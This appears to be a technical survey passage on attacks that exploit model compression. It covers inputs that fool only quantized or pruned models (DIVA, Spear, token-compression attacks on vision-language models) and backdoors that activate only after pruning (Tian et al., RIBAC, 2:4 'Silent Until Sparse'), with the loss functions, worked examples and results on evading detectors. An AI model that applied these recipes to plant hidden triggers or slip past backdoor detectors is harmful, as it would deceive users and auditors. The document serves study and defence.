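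In a deep network, each pixel affects the output through both kept and deleted weights, so the attacker has to search for a change that makes the two models disagree. Ordinary attacks are not designed to do this. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), which presents a tool for testing compressed models, reports results for two standard attacks on three compressed classifiers of handwritten digits. On average, only 18.6 out of 10,000 adversarial inputs made the original and compressed models disagree.

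### DIVA: rewarding disagreement

Hao and colleagues designed an attack called DIVA, short for "differential evasive attack", to find such changes. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives to the correct label for the image x, and q(x) the probability that the adapted model gives to it. DIVA looks for the change δ that maximises

p(x + δ) − c · q(x + δ),

where no pixel may change by more than ε. The first term rewards the attacker for keeping the original model right, and the second for making the adapted model wrong. The number c sets the balance between them. Hao and colleagues used c = 1 by default, although the best value varied between networks from 0.1 to 10.

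DIVA maximises this expression with the same small steps as projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack described in the previous section. In one example, a ResNet50 and its quantized version both correctly classify a photograph as a pineapple, with 100.0% and 98.5% confidence, so the expression starts at 0.015. After the attack, the original still classifies the photograph as a pineapple with 76.1% confidence, but the quantized model classifies it as a cairn, a pile of stones, with 79.2%. The quantized model's confidence in "pineapple" is then at most 20.8%, so the expression has risen to at least 0.55. The altered photograph looks unchanged to a person.

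The attack has three versions, depending on what the attacker can obtain:

- In the white-box version, the attacker has both models and can calculate the expression directly.
- In the semi-black-box version, the attacker has only the adapted model, perhaps from a device bought in a shop. The attacker trains a full-precision substitute for the original to imitate the adapted model's answers, then runs DIVA on the substitute and the adapted model.
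- In the black-box version, the attacker has neither model's weights, and so trains a substitute for the original and compresses it to get a substitute for the adapted model.

Hao and colleagues tested all three on ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121 models quantized to 8 bits. They used 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and all the relevant models classified these photographs correctly before the attack. Changes were again limited to 8/255, and each attack took at most 20 steps. An attack succeeded only if the adapted model got the altered image wrong and the original still got it right.

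White-box DIVA succeeded on 92.3% to 97% of images, depending on the network. PGD, which targeted only the quantized model, succeeded on 30.2% to 50.9%. Its rate was lower mainly because its inputs often fooled the original model too. The semi-black-box version of DIVA succeeded on 71.1% to 96.2%, and the black-box version on 30.3% to 77.2%.

White-box DIVA fooled the quantized models almost as often as PGD did, even though it also tries to keep the original model correct. It succeeded on 95.1% to 97.0% of images, compared with 98.4% to 98.7% for PGD, counting errors whether or not the original made them too. DIVA did worst on a stricter test, in which the adapted model's wrong answer also had to be outside the original's five most likely labels. Black-box DIVA, which works without a copy of either model, passed on only 17.6% to 21% of images, fewer than PGD. It mostly caused confusion between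 labels that the original already ranked as likely.

### Pruned models, where PGD often suffices

The results for pruned models come only from the white-box version of the attack. Hao and colleagues pruned the same three networks to a third of their original size and fine-tuned them, and also made versions that were both pruned and quantized. DIVA succeeded on at least 97.8% of images in every case, even under the stricter test. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's than it had been on quantized models, although DIVA still did clearly better under the stricter test in most settings. On the networks that were pruned but not quantized, both attacks fooled the pruned model every time.

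PGD did well because the pruned models already differed so much from their originals that an attack on a pruned model often happened to leave the original correct. Hao and colleagues found that exactly one of the two models was right on 17.1% to 33.5% of ordinary images for pruned models, compared with 6.3% to 8.1% for quantized ones. The models' average confidence in the correct label also differed by 10 to 36.1 percentage points before any attack.

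DIVA's advantage therefore depends on how closely the pruned model follows the original. These pruned models did not follow it closely, perhaps partly because Hao and colleagues fine-tuned them on only 20,000 images, while ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million. A company that retrains more thoroughly might get a pruned model that behaves more like the quantized ones, and an attacker would then gain more from DIVA. The experiments also leave open whether an attacker who has only the pruned model can build a good enough substitute for the dense one. The attacker doesn't need a substitute when the dense model is public, as it often is.

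### A face-recognition model on a phone processor

Hao and colleagues also attacked a face-recognition model of the kind that might run on a security camera or a phone, but the model was quantized, so the attack is not evidence about pruning.

The researchers fine-tuned VGGFace to recognise 150 public figures, using most of a set of 11,640 photographs. They then quantized it for the kind of processor found in an iPhone. The original identified 99.4% of faces correctly and the quantized version 99.0%. On 450 photographs that both models identified correctly, white-box DIVA succeeded 98% of the time. In one example, the quantized model identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original identified him correctly with 93.4% confidence.

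DIVA needs gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. The mobile software could run the model but did not provide gradients, so Hao and colleagues took them from the version used in training. An attacker who copies a model from a phone may need a similar workaround.

They also tried to make the model pick a particular person. In a test on ten people, they narrowed the wrong answer to an average of 8.3 candidates out of 150. This would be poor for impersonating one individual, but good enough for avoiding recognition. In both tests, the attack altered pixels in an image file. Someone standing in front of a camera would need a physical version, such as a printed pattern that still works from different distances and angles.

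### Spear: training a network to produce the attack

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Spear*, write the mask into the attacker's objective. Developers commonly test a compressed model by making adversarial inputs on the dense model and checking that both respond in a similar way. Yu and colleagues argue that this test misses inputs that affect only the compressed model. In the notation of this report, their objective for pruned models has three parts:

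- minimise L(f(x; W), y), the dense model's error on the ordinary image;
- maximise L(f(x + δ; M ⊙ W), y), the pruned model's error on the altered image;
- minimise the size of δ, which may not exceed ε.

They replace the mask with a quantization function to get the equivalent objective for quantized models.

DIVA starts a new search for every image, whereas Spear trains an attacker network that takes an ordinary image and returns an altered one. A second network, the detector, classifies images as altered or ordinary, which pushes the attacker network towards smaller changes. The dense and compressed models stay fixed during training. The attacker network's training loss is lower when these two models disagree on an altered image, measured by both their top answers and the probabilities they give to every class.

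Spear's published formulas do not ensure that the dense model stays correct on altered images. The dense model appears in the objective only with the ordinary image, and the attacker cannot influence that term. The training loss rewards disagreement between the two models on altered images, even when the dense model is wrong and the pruned one is right. DIVA avoids this problem because its first term directly rewards a correct answer from the original model. Whether Spear leaves the dense model correct therefore has to be judged from the experiments.

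For image classification, Yu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer. Spear hurt the compressed models about as much as standard attacks did, or more, while its effect on the dense models was "trivial". They show this comparison only in a graph. In a separate experiment on a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, accuracy under Spear was 69.5% with a change limit of 0.001, 50.6% at 0.01 and 19.8% at 0.1. The most important part of the loss compared the two models' full probabilities on altered images. Without it, accuracy at the largest limit rose to 31.2%.

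DIVA's limit of 8/255, about 0.03, lies between the two larger limits. At that limit, DIVA fooled almost every pruned model on almost every image. This suggests that searching separately for each image is a stronger attack than using a trained attacker network. But the two papers used different models, and DIVA's test included only images that the models had classified correctly before the attack.

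Yu and colleagues also attacked two object detectors, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, which draw boxes around objects in a photograph and label them. Detectors are scored from 0 to 100 by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how often it is right. The table gives the scores for pruned models under PGD and Spear at two change limits.

| Pruned detector | PGD, 0.001 | Spear, 0.001 | PGD, 0.1 | Spear, 0.1 |
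|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, 90% sparsity | 37.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 | 30.4 |
| RetinaNet, 2:4 sparsity | 37.9 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, 90% sparsity | 41.3 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, 2:4 sparsity | 42.0 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 32.0 |

Spear lowers the score by 0.9 to 3.8 points more than PGD does. The 2:4 rows show most clearly why Yu and colleagues distrust PGD, the usual test. Under PGD, the 2:4 version of Mask R-CNN scores almost exactly the same as the dense one, which gets 41.9 at the smaller limit and 35.1 at the larger. Spear lowers the pruned model's score by more than three further points at both limits, so a developer who ran only PGD would wrongly conclude that pruning had done no harm.

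For the detectors, Yu and colleagues report no scores for dense models under Spear. In one illustrated street scene, the dense Mask R-CNN correctly outlines a person on a pedestrian crossing, while the compressed version labels the person a snowboard. This shows that such inputs exist but not how common they are. Unlike Hao and colleagues, Yu and colleagues also do not count how often the pruned model is wrong and the dense model right about the same altered image. Their evidence that Spear can evade a check on the dense model is therefore weaker.

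Yu and colleagues describe Spear as a white-box attack with access to the original model, but its training loss also uses the compressed model's outputs. Knowing which weights were pruned would not be enough to reconstruct their pruned classifiers, because they retrained the remaining weights. An attacker would probably have to copy the pruned model from a device, and would also need a large set of images to train the attacker network. Yu and colleagues used images from ImageNet.

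### Newer attacks on compressed images

Researchers returned to the same goal in 2026 with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models divide a picture into small pieces, called tokens, and some systems save computation by discarding the tokens that seem least important. The attacks try to make a model fail only when this compression is on. Discarding tokens leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not pruning in the sense used here.

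Token compression lets an attacker influence what is discarded, because the compressor selects tokens based on the image, whereas a pruned model's mask is fixed in advance. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) presents an attack called CAA that mainly alters regions the compressor had ranked as unimportant. This changes the ranking, so the compressor discards tokens the model needs. The uncompressed model still has all the tokens and is largely unaffected. CAA also corrupts the content of the tokens that survive. Models became more vulnerable as the compressor kept fewer tokens.

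CAA works best if the attacker knows the compression settings. Another attack, CAGE, targets tokens likely to survive under many possible settings. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) assumes a less informed attacker, who has only the vision encoder (the part of the model that turns the picture into tokens) and does not know which compressor the system uses or how many tokens it keeps. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs its attack with a detector that monitors the model's internal values for a pattern learned from known examples of the attack.

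### Comparing the models and retraining them

DIVA works because the engineer consults only the dense model. If the device also records its own answer, the company can compare the two, and every successful DIVA input will show up as a disagreement. Neither Hao and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested this defence, but it would raise false alarms. In DIVA's measurements, exactly one of the two models was right on 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary images for quantized models and 17.1% to 33.5% for pruned ones, so a check that flagged every disagreement would wrongly flag at least those shares.

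The company could flag only large differences in confidence. This looks promising for quantized models, where the average difference in confidence in the correct label was 7.9 percentage points on ordinary images and 56.6 to 72.4 points under DIVA. For pruned models, that average could reach 36.1 points without any attack, so the threshold would have to be much higher. An attacker who knew about the check could also stop as soon as the pruned model's answer changed, or use a standard attack that leads both models to the same wrong answer. Sending every image to a server would defeat the purpose of running the model on the device, so a company could realistically compare only a sample.

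Adversarial training makes these attacks harder to hide, though it does not stop them from causing errors. Hao and colleagues quantized an adversarially trained ResNet50. With c = 5, DIVA fooled the quantized model while leaving the original correct on only 12.8% of images, compared with 10.5% for PGD. Lowering c to 1.5 widened DIVA's lead, but its success rate was still far below the 92.3% or more it had achieved against ordinary quantized networks. Both attacks still reduced the quantized model's accuracy to about 22%, but the original was usually wrong on the images that fooled it, so an engineer who re-checked them would notice the problem. Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shrinks the region where the two models disagree.

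This experiment did not include a pruned model. Yu and colleagues report early signs that training on Spear's inputs helps compressed models, but they leave a full study to later work. The adversarial pruning methods in the previous section might also help, although they aim to make the pruned model accurate under attack and do not require it to agree with the dense one.

### Changing the mask at random

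With Random Mask Selection, the device keeps several masks for the same weights and picks one at random each time it runs the model, so an input that an attacker prepared for one mask may be processed with another. The method was also adapted to existing chips so that switching masks does not slow them down.

The obvious response is to attack all the masks at once. If the device chooses evenly among K masks, the attacker can move each pixel in the direction given by the sign of

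(1/K) Σₖ ∇L(f(x + δ; Mₖ ⊙ W), y),

where ∇L measures how the loss changes with each pixel. This averages the gradient over all the masks, so it takes K times as much computation per step. For a single row of weights, switching masks gives no protection against this attacker. Each weight has the same sign under every mask that keeps it, so one change to the input is the worst possible change for all the masks together. Any benefit has to come from a deep network, where a pixel may raise the loss under one mask and lower it under another.

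The published summary of Random Mask Selection claims better robustness than dense models but mentions no test against an attacker who averages over masks. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran this test on a closely related defence in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*. They left a network's random initial weights untrained and searched for masks that made the network accurate on adversarial inputs. Attacks made for one mask transferred poorly to others. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 correctly classified 44% to 48% of inputs that PGD had made for the mask in use, and 60% to 74% of those made for a different mask. Their defence switches at random between six masks, which keep from 5% to 30% of the weights.

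Against 20-step PGD, the defence had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 50.2% for a dense ResNet18 with adversarial training. Its robust accuracy fell to 57.6% when the attacker averaged gradients over all six masks, and to 59.1% when the attacker averaged the masks' predictions and attacked the result. The stronger attack therefore removed almost half of the defence's advantage, leaving about seven points. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 81.7% to 77.5%.

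The defence's advantage may be even smaller than seven points. AutoAttack, the stronger combination of attacks described in the previous section, reduced the defence's accuracy to 51.9% and the dense model's to 46.4%, a gap of 5.5 points. Averaging over masks was therefore not the most effective attack that Fu and colleagues tried, and they did not report combining it with AutoAttack. They also did not test inputs designed to fool a masked network while leaving a dense one correct.

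An earlier defence shows that such tests can mislead. Stochastic activation pruning randomly drops some of a network's intermediate values, rather than its weights, each time the network runs. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that a known attack failed on most images when researchers ran it against a correct implementation of this defence, even with more than 10,000 steps. When they calculated gradients without the random dropping but still ran the network with it, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The defence had mainly made useful gradients hard to find, and the attack could get them from the undefended network.

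Attackers can also use random masks. *RaPA* (2025) describes an attack that randomly prunes the attacker's own copy of a model at every step, so that the input doesn't depend too heavily on a few weights. This made the inputs more likely to fool models that the attacker had never seen. An attacker might try the same thing against Random Mask Selection without knowing which masks the device holds. If the masks come from a trained model, the attacker could also use gradients from the dense network. This would be unlikely to work against the networks of Fu and colleagues, because their dense network has random weights and its answers are little better than random.

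## The first backdoors built around pruning

DIVA and Spear search for inputs on which a dense model and its pruned version already disagree. An attacker who handles the model before it reaches the device can instead create the disagreement by planting a backdoor that works only in the pruned model. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021), the attacker supplies the dense model that the user will prune. In *RIBAC* (Phan, Shi and colleagues, 2022), the attacker starts with a clean dense model and plants the backdoor during pruning.

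Both attacks target small image classifiers, and later work has gone further. *Mind Your Heart* (2022), for example, adapts hidden backdoors to multi-exit networks, which can stop at an intermediate layer and output a prediction from there. The two earlier designs still show how much this kind of attack depends on who prunes the model.

### A dense model that passes inspection

In Tian and colleagues' scenario, a public repository tests the attacker's dense model for backdoors, finds none and publishes it. A developer then prunes the model and checks its accuracy, but relies on the repository's security test. Tian and colleagues compare this to "time-of-check, time-of-use" flaws in ordinary software, where a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed.

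The example row from earlier, (0.9, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4), shows how a backdoor can stay inactive until pruning. On the input (−0.5, 0, 0, 0), the dense row and the pruned row (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0) both give a score of −0.45, so the answer is "no". Suppose the trigger adds 1 to the third entry and 1.5 to the fourth. In the dense row, these changes contribute 0.6 and −0.6, which cancel out, so the answer is still "no". Pruning removes the −0.4, so the pruned row's score rises by 0.6 to 0.15 and the answer changes to "yes".

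To get this effect in a whole network, the attacker trains the dense and pruned models together. Let x′ be the image x with the trigger added, y the correct label and t the label the attacker wants. For each training image, the attacker minimises

(1 − β) L(f(x; W), y) + β L(f(x′; W), y) + α [(1 − γ) L(f(x; M ⊙ W), y) + γ L(f(x′; M ⊙ W), t)].

The four losses have different purposes:

- L(f(x; W), y) keeps the dense model accurate on ordinary images.
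- L(f(x′; W), y) teaches the dense model to ignore the trigger.
- L(f(x; M ⊙ W), y) keeps the pruned model accurate, so that it passes the developer's check.
- L(f(x′; M ⊙ W), t) teaches the pruned model to answer t whenever it sees the trigger.

At the start of each training step, the attacker prunes the current weights to get the pruned model, then calculates all four losses and updates W. The numbers α, β and γ balance the losses. Tian and colleagues used α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for pruning. They say this γ gives priority to ordinary images, but in their printed formula it gives the backdoor nine tenths of the weighting in the pruned model's loss. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check their code.

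A second version, the distilled attack, makes the dense model harder to distinguish from a clean one. It replaces the correct label in the two dense losses with the probabilities a clean model assigns to each class. It also adds training images altered to make the dense and clean models disagree as much as possible, so that training can remove those disagreements. The results below are for this version unless stated otherwise.

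### Predicting how the user will prune

The attacker needs to predict the user's mask accurately. Tian and colleagues assumed that the user runs an automatic tool from the open-source toolkit NNI. The user gives the tool an overall pruning rate and some validation images, and the tool searches for the share of filters to remove from each layer. Within a layer, it removes the filters whose weights have the smallest total magnitude.

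Even an attacker who knows the overall pruning rate does not know the rate for each layer, which depends on the model. The attacker therefore trains a clean model, runs the tool on it and uses the resulting layer rates to train the backdoored model. The tool may choose different rates for the backdoored model because its weights differ, in which case the attacker retrains with the new rates until they match the ones the tool chooses. One round was usually enough. The exception was an undistilled attack on ResNet-18, where repeating the process raised the attack success rate from 73.1% to 98.2%.

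An attacker who does not know the overall pruning rate can prepare for a range of rates. Tian and colleagues chose 30% to 50%. At each training step, they made three pruned copies of the model, at 30%, 50% and a random rate in between, and averaged their losses.

### Before and after pruning

Tian and colleagues tested three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a small white square. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained five models, each with a different target label. They counted an attack as successful if the pruned model gave a triggered image the target label, excluding images that already belonged to the target class. The table gives average results for a known pruning rate of 30%.

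| Dataset and network | Dense accuracy (%) | Dense accuracy with trigger (%) | Pruned accuracy (%) | Attack success after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.9 | 93.1 | 91.6 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 92.1 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 92.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
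| GTSRB, MobileNet | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

The trigger lowered the dense models' accuracy by about one point at most, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have seen almost nothing wrong. After pruning, it worked on roughly 90% or more of images. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 3.9 points in the worst case, a drop that a developer would probably accept as a normal effect of pruning.

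When the attacker knew only the range of possible pruning rates, the attack's success rate stayed above 89% at pruning rates from 30% to 50%, except for VGG-16 on GTSRB, where it was 65% at 30% pruning. Backdoors built for exactly 30% pruning often weakened quickly at other rates, so preparing for a range was worth the extra training.

The attack depends more on the pruning rule. In the published version of the paper, Tian and colleagues kept the automatic tool but ranked filters by the sum of their squared weights instead of their magnitudes, which made little difference. They then tried FPGM, a rule that removes the filters that others can most easily replace. Some backdoors still succeeded more than 95% of the time at pruning rates that kept accuracy acceptable, but others were much weaker.

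### Running the detectors on both versions

Tian and colleagues ran two detectors on the dense models. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) is a classifier that takes a whole model as input and gives it a suspicion score. They trained it on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models for each network and dataset. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image. An unusually small patch for one label suggests a backdoor.

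They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table compares ordinary backdoors with distilled pruning backdoors on CIFAR-10, before and after pruning. The user pruned at 30% when the attacker knew the rate and at 40% when the attacker knew only the range.

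| Detector and network | Ordinary backdoor | Known rate, dense | Known rate, pruned | Range only, dense | Range only, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MNTD, ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| MNTD, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Neural Cleanse, VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Neural Cleanse, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
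| Neural Cleanse, MobileNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both detectors did much worse on the dense models than on ordinary backdoors, except for MNTD on VGG-16, which did not work properly even on ordinary backdoors. With a threshold that flagged at most 10% of clean models, MNTD still detected 38% of the distilled pruning backdoors on CIFAR-10, compared with 73% of ordinary backdoors. Neural Cleanse detected 28% of the distilled ones across both datasets. Each AUC comes from only five backdoored and ten clean models, so small differences between AUCs mean little.

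The undistilled attack gave less consistent results. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, Neural Cleanse had a perfect AUC when the attacker had prepared for a range of pruning rates. On GTSRB, MNTD rated the undistilled models as less suspicious than clean ones, with AUCs from 0.01 to 0.36. It did the same with clean models trained to withstand pruning, so that training, rather than the backdoor, probably caused the low scores. A version of MNTD trained on such models might do better, but Tian and colleagues did not test one.

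Running the detectors on the pruned models exposed most of the backdoors. The main failure was on VGG-16 with a range of pruning rates, where Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.18. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test the model they will deploy. Because developers may not have the computing power to test many pruned versions, they also suggest that repositories test them at a range of settings and publish which ones they checked.

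An attacker can make the active backdoor harder to find. Tian and colleagues combined their attack with an existing method that makes every class a target and varies the trigger's position. On two networks, Neural Cleanse's AUC then stayed at or below 0.7 even after pruning, while the attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. MNTD still detected these models easily.

### RIBAC: planting the backdoor while pruning

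RIBAC's attacker is the malicious contractor from the first section, who prunes a clean dense model and returns it with a backdoor.

In the example row, an honest contractor who must keep two weights would use magnitude pruning and choose the mask (1, 0, 1, 0). Suppose a trigger adds 2 to the second entry of the input and subtracts 1.5 from the fourth. It doesn't change the dense row's score, because its contributions of −0.6 and 0.6 cancel out, or the honestly pruned row's score, because pruning removed both of the weights it acts on. A malicious contractor can instead choose the mask (1, 0, 0, 1), which deletes the −0.3 but keeps the −0.4, and leaves both remaining weights at their original values. The trigger then raises the score by 0.6, which changes the answer for the input (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) from "no" to "yes".

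For a whole network, Phan and colleagues adjust the trigger τ along with the weights and the mask, to find

min over W, M and τ of Σ [L(f(x; M ⊙ W), y) + β L(f(clip(x + τ); M ⊙ W), t)],

where the mask has a fixed number of ones and "clip" keeps pixel values within the valid range. The first loss preserves ordinary accuracy and the second makes the trigger work. The trigger covers the whole image but may change each colour value by no more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, so it is practically invisible. The dense model does not appear in the objective because the attacker leaves it alone.

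Magnitude pruning suits this purpose badly, since a small weight may matter a great deal to the backdoor. RIBAC instead uses learned importance scores, as HYDRA and HARP do for the opposite purpose of making a network robust. Training has two stages:

1. The attacker freezes the weights at their original values and adjusts the scores and the trigger until the mask supports both the ordinary task and the backdoor.
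2. The attacker freezes the mask and adjusts the surviving weights and the trigger, mainly to recover ordinary accuracy.

Adjusting everything at once gave a less accurate pruned model. The first stage alone produced a very high attack success rate with a small loss of ordinary accuracy, so a contractor may be able to plant a backdoor just by choosing which weights to delete. But the attacker also optimises the trigger, and small fixed changes can fool even untouched networks on many images, as earlier sections described. Phan and colleagues do not report how often their trigger fools the clean dense model, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the mask.

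### Why the order matters

The attacker could also plant a backdoor and prune in separate steps. Phan and colleagues tested both orders with WaNet, an existing backdoor method that uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. At 50% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was about 93% in either order. At 32-fold compression, which keeps about 3% of the weights, the success rate was 38.9% when the backdoor was planted first and 90.0% when the network was pruned first. RIBAC, which prunes and plants the backdoor together, reached 100%.

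Pruning an already backdoored network deletes weights that the backdoor may need. Ordinary accuracy also fell to 39.1% in the network that was backdoored first. Training after pruning lets the surviving weights learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Phan and colleagues do not describe any retraining after pruning for the backdoor-first network, so their comparison probably measures the benefit of retraining as well as the effect of order. Tian and colleagues also plant their backdoor before pruning, but they avoid this problem by including the expected pruning in their training, which WaNet does not do.

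RIBAC's lead over pruning first is largest on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the success rates at 32-fold compression were 99.3% and 53.1%. Much of this gap probably comes from the triggers. RIBAC's figures here are for an all-to-all backdoor, which must make the network give each image the next label in the list. WaNet's network has to recognise the image before it can give the next label, so its success rate is close to its ordinary accuracy. Even with a dense network, that rate was only 58%. RIBAC learns a separate trigger for each target label, so the trigger can determine the answer.

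### Results by compression rate

The next table compares RIBAC's ordinary accuracy with that of standard magnitude pruning. In this comparison, every trigger leads to the same target label. The unpruned networks scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

| Compression | Sparsity | CIFAR-10, standard (%) | CIFAR-10, RIBAC (%) | Tiny ImageNet, standard (%) | Tiny ImageNet, RIBAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
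| 2× | 50% | 94.5 | 94.4 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| 4× | 75% | 94.7 | 94.6 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| 8× | 87.5% | 94.9 | 94.4 | 60.2 | 60.5 |
| 16× | 93.8% | 94.0 | 94.3 | 59.2 | 59.7 |
| 32× | 96.9% | 91.5 | 91.8 | 55.6 | 54.0 |

RIBAC's attack success rate was 100% at every compression rate on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.7% on Tiny ImageNet. On both datasets, its accuracy on normal inputs was within half a point of standard pruning, except on Tiny ImageNet at 32-fold compression, where it was 1.7 points lower. On GTSRB, the attack also succeeded every time, and the accuracy gap was never more than 0.7 points. A client who checks only the size and accuracy of the returned model would have no reason to reject it.

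### What the detectors missed

Phan and colleagues tested RIBAC's pruned models against four defences. Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor by removing units that respond weakly to clean images. As it removed more units, ordinary accuracy and attack success both fell, but attack success always stayed higher than accuracy. STRIP blends a suspicious image with several others and raises an alarm if the model keeps giving the same answer. The blending disrupted RIBAC's faint trigger, so the predictions varied as much as a clean model's. Neural Cleanse's scores stayed below its alarm threshold on every dataset tested. GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence the answer, produced heat maps similar to those of a clean model.

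These results depend heavily on the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, and STRIP works best on a trigger that still works after images are blended, whereas RIBAC's trigger is faint and covers the whole image. A similar trigger might evade both detectors in a dense network too. Phan and colleagues did not test RIBAC against MNTD, the detector that was most successful against the pruned models of Tian and colleagues, so it is unproven that RIBAC can evade detection in general.

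### What a defender can check, and what each attacker needs

Checking the dense model misses both attacks. In the attack by Tian and colleagues, the attacker supplies a dense model with an inactive backdoor and specially prepared weights, which a better detector might recognise. RIBAC's dense model contains no trace of the attack, so even a perfect detector would pass it.

A client who suspects a RIBAC contractor can remove the backdoor entirely by discarding the pruned model and pruning the clean original, whereas a developer who prunes a model from Tian and colleagues' attacker activates the backdoor. That developer could use an unusual pruning method or fine-tune the model first, but neither is a dependable defence, because some of the backdoors survived a change of method and Tian and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

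In the attack by Tian and colleagues, the attacker must control the training of a model that people want to download and must predict the user's pruning tool and approximate pruning rate. The user must also not change the weights except by pruning. This last assumption is restrictive, because automatic pruning tools were originally designed to fine-tune the model as they prune. Tian and colleagues used a version without fine-tuning, arguing that many users lack the original training data. The attack's advantage is its simple trigger, a white square that could in principle be a sticker on a road sign, although the experiments only edited image files.

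RIBAC's attacker needs the dense model, labelled images to train on and a client who will deploy the result. Using the backdoor is harder than planting it, because the attacker must add a precise, faint pattern to the whole image. Adding the pattern is easier in an app that accepts uploaded files than in a camera that takes its own pictures.

Phan and colleagues argue that attackers could realistically exploit outsourced pruning, because well-known companies often supply the dense models and clients check the compression stage less closely. They give no figures on how many companies outsource pruning, and free tools make it easy to do in-house. Outsourcing is more plausible when a model has to fit an unusual chip. An attacker could create a similar opportunity by uploading a pruned copy of a popular model to a public hub.

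A contractor with permission to retrain the model could plant an ordinary backdoor after pruning, as the WaNet experiment showed. To prevent this, a client might forbid retraining and check that every surviving weight matches the original. RIBAC's first stage would pass that check because it changes only the mask. The client could also ask which pruning rule the contractor used and rerun it on the original model, but a rule based on learned importance scores would be difficult to reproduce without the contractor's data and settings.

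## A backdoor guaranteed to appear under 2:4 pruning

The attack by Tian and colleagues works only if the attacker predicts how much the user will prune each layer. 2:4 sparsity leaves much less to predict, because the user chooses no pruning rate and the rule always keeps the two largest of every four consecutive weights. An attacker who sets the weights therefore also determines the pruning mask.

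Guo and colleagues based their attack, *Silent Until Sparse* (SUS), on this fact. They released the paper in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. As in the older attack, the attacker publishes the dense model on a public hub and the user prunes it.

### Training the kept weights, then the others

Tian and colleagues train the dense and pruned models together, whereas SUS trains them one after the other. The attacker starts from a network with random weights or one already trained on ordinary images, applies the 2:4 rule to get a mask M, and holds that mask fixed. As before, x′ is the triggered image, y the correct label and t the attacker's label. In the first phase, the attacker trains only the weights that the mask keeps, to minimise

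L(f(x; M ⊙ W), y) + L(f(x′; M ⊙ W), t).

This produces an ordinary backdoored network in which half the weights are zero. In the second phase, the attacker freezes the trained weights and lets the zeros grow into new weights that hide the backdoor. The attacker changes only these hiding weights, to minimise

L(f(x; W), y) + L(f(x′; W), y).

The dense model now learns to give triggered images their correct label. Throughout this phase, the hiding weights must stay small enough for the 2:4 rule to delete them. When the user prunes the model, pruning removes these weights and leaves the backdoored network from the first phase unchanged.

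The row (0.9, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4) could result from such training. Suppose it belongs to a unit that fires when its score is above 1.0, and that the trigger sets all four inputs to 1. After the first phase, the row is (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0), so the trigger produces a score of 1.5 and the unit fires. The second phase adds the weights −0.3 and −0.4, which lower the score to 0.8 and keep the unit from firing. Pruning removes those two weights, so the score returns to 1.5 and the unit fires again.

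The smaller of the two kept weights limits how far the hiding weights can lower the score. Here it is 0.6, so each hiding weight must be below 0.6 in magnitude, and together they can lower the score by just under 1.2. If the first phase had produced (1.3, 0, 0.2, 0), the trigger would also give a score of 1.5, but the hiding weights could lower it by less than 0.4, so it would stay above 1.1 and the unit would still fire in the dense model. Guo and colleagues therefore added an optional floor, τ, which pushes the magnitude of every kept weight up to at least τ during the first phase.

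### How reordering the columns can break the attack

The user may reorder the columns of the weights before pruning, which breaks up the attacker's groups of four. Pool and Yu introduced this step in *Channel Permutations for N:M Sparsity* (2021) because plain 2:4 pruning sometimes deletes a large weight that is in the same group as two larger ones.

Reordering does not change what the dense network computes. A unit's score is a sum, so the order of its terms does not matter as long as each input moves with its weight. Each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the tool reorders the previous layer's rows to match. It does this once, before deployment, so the device does no extra work.

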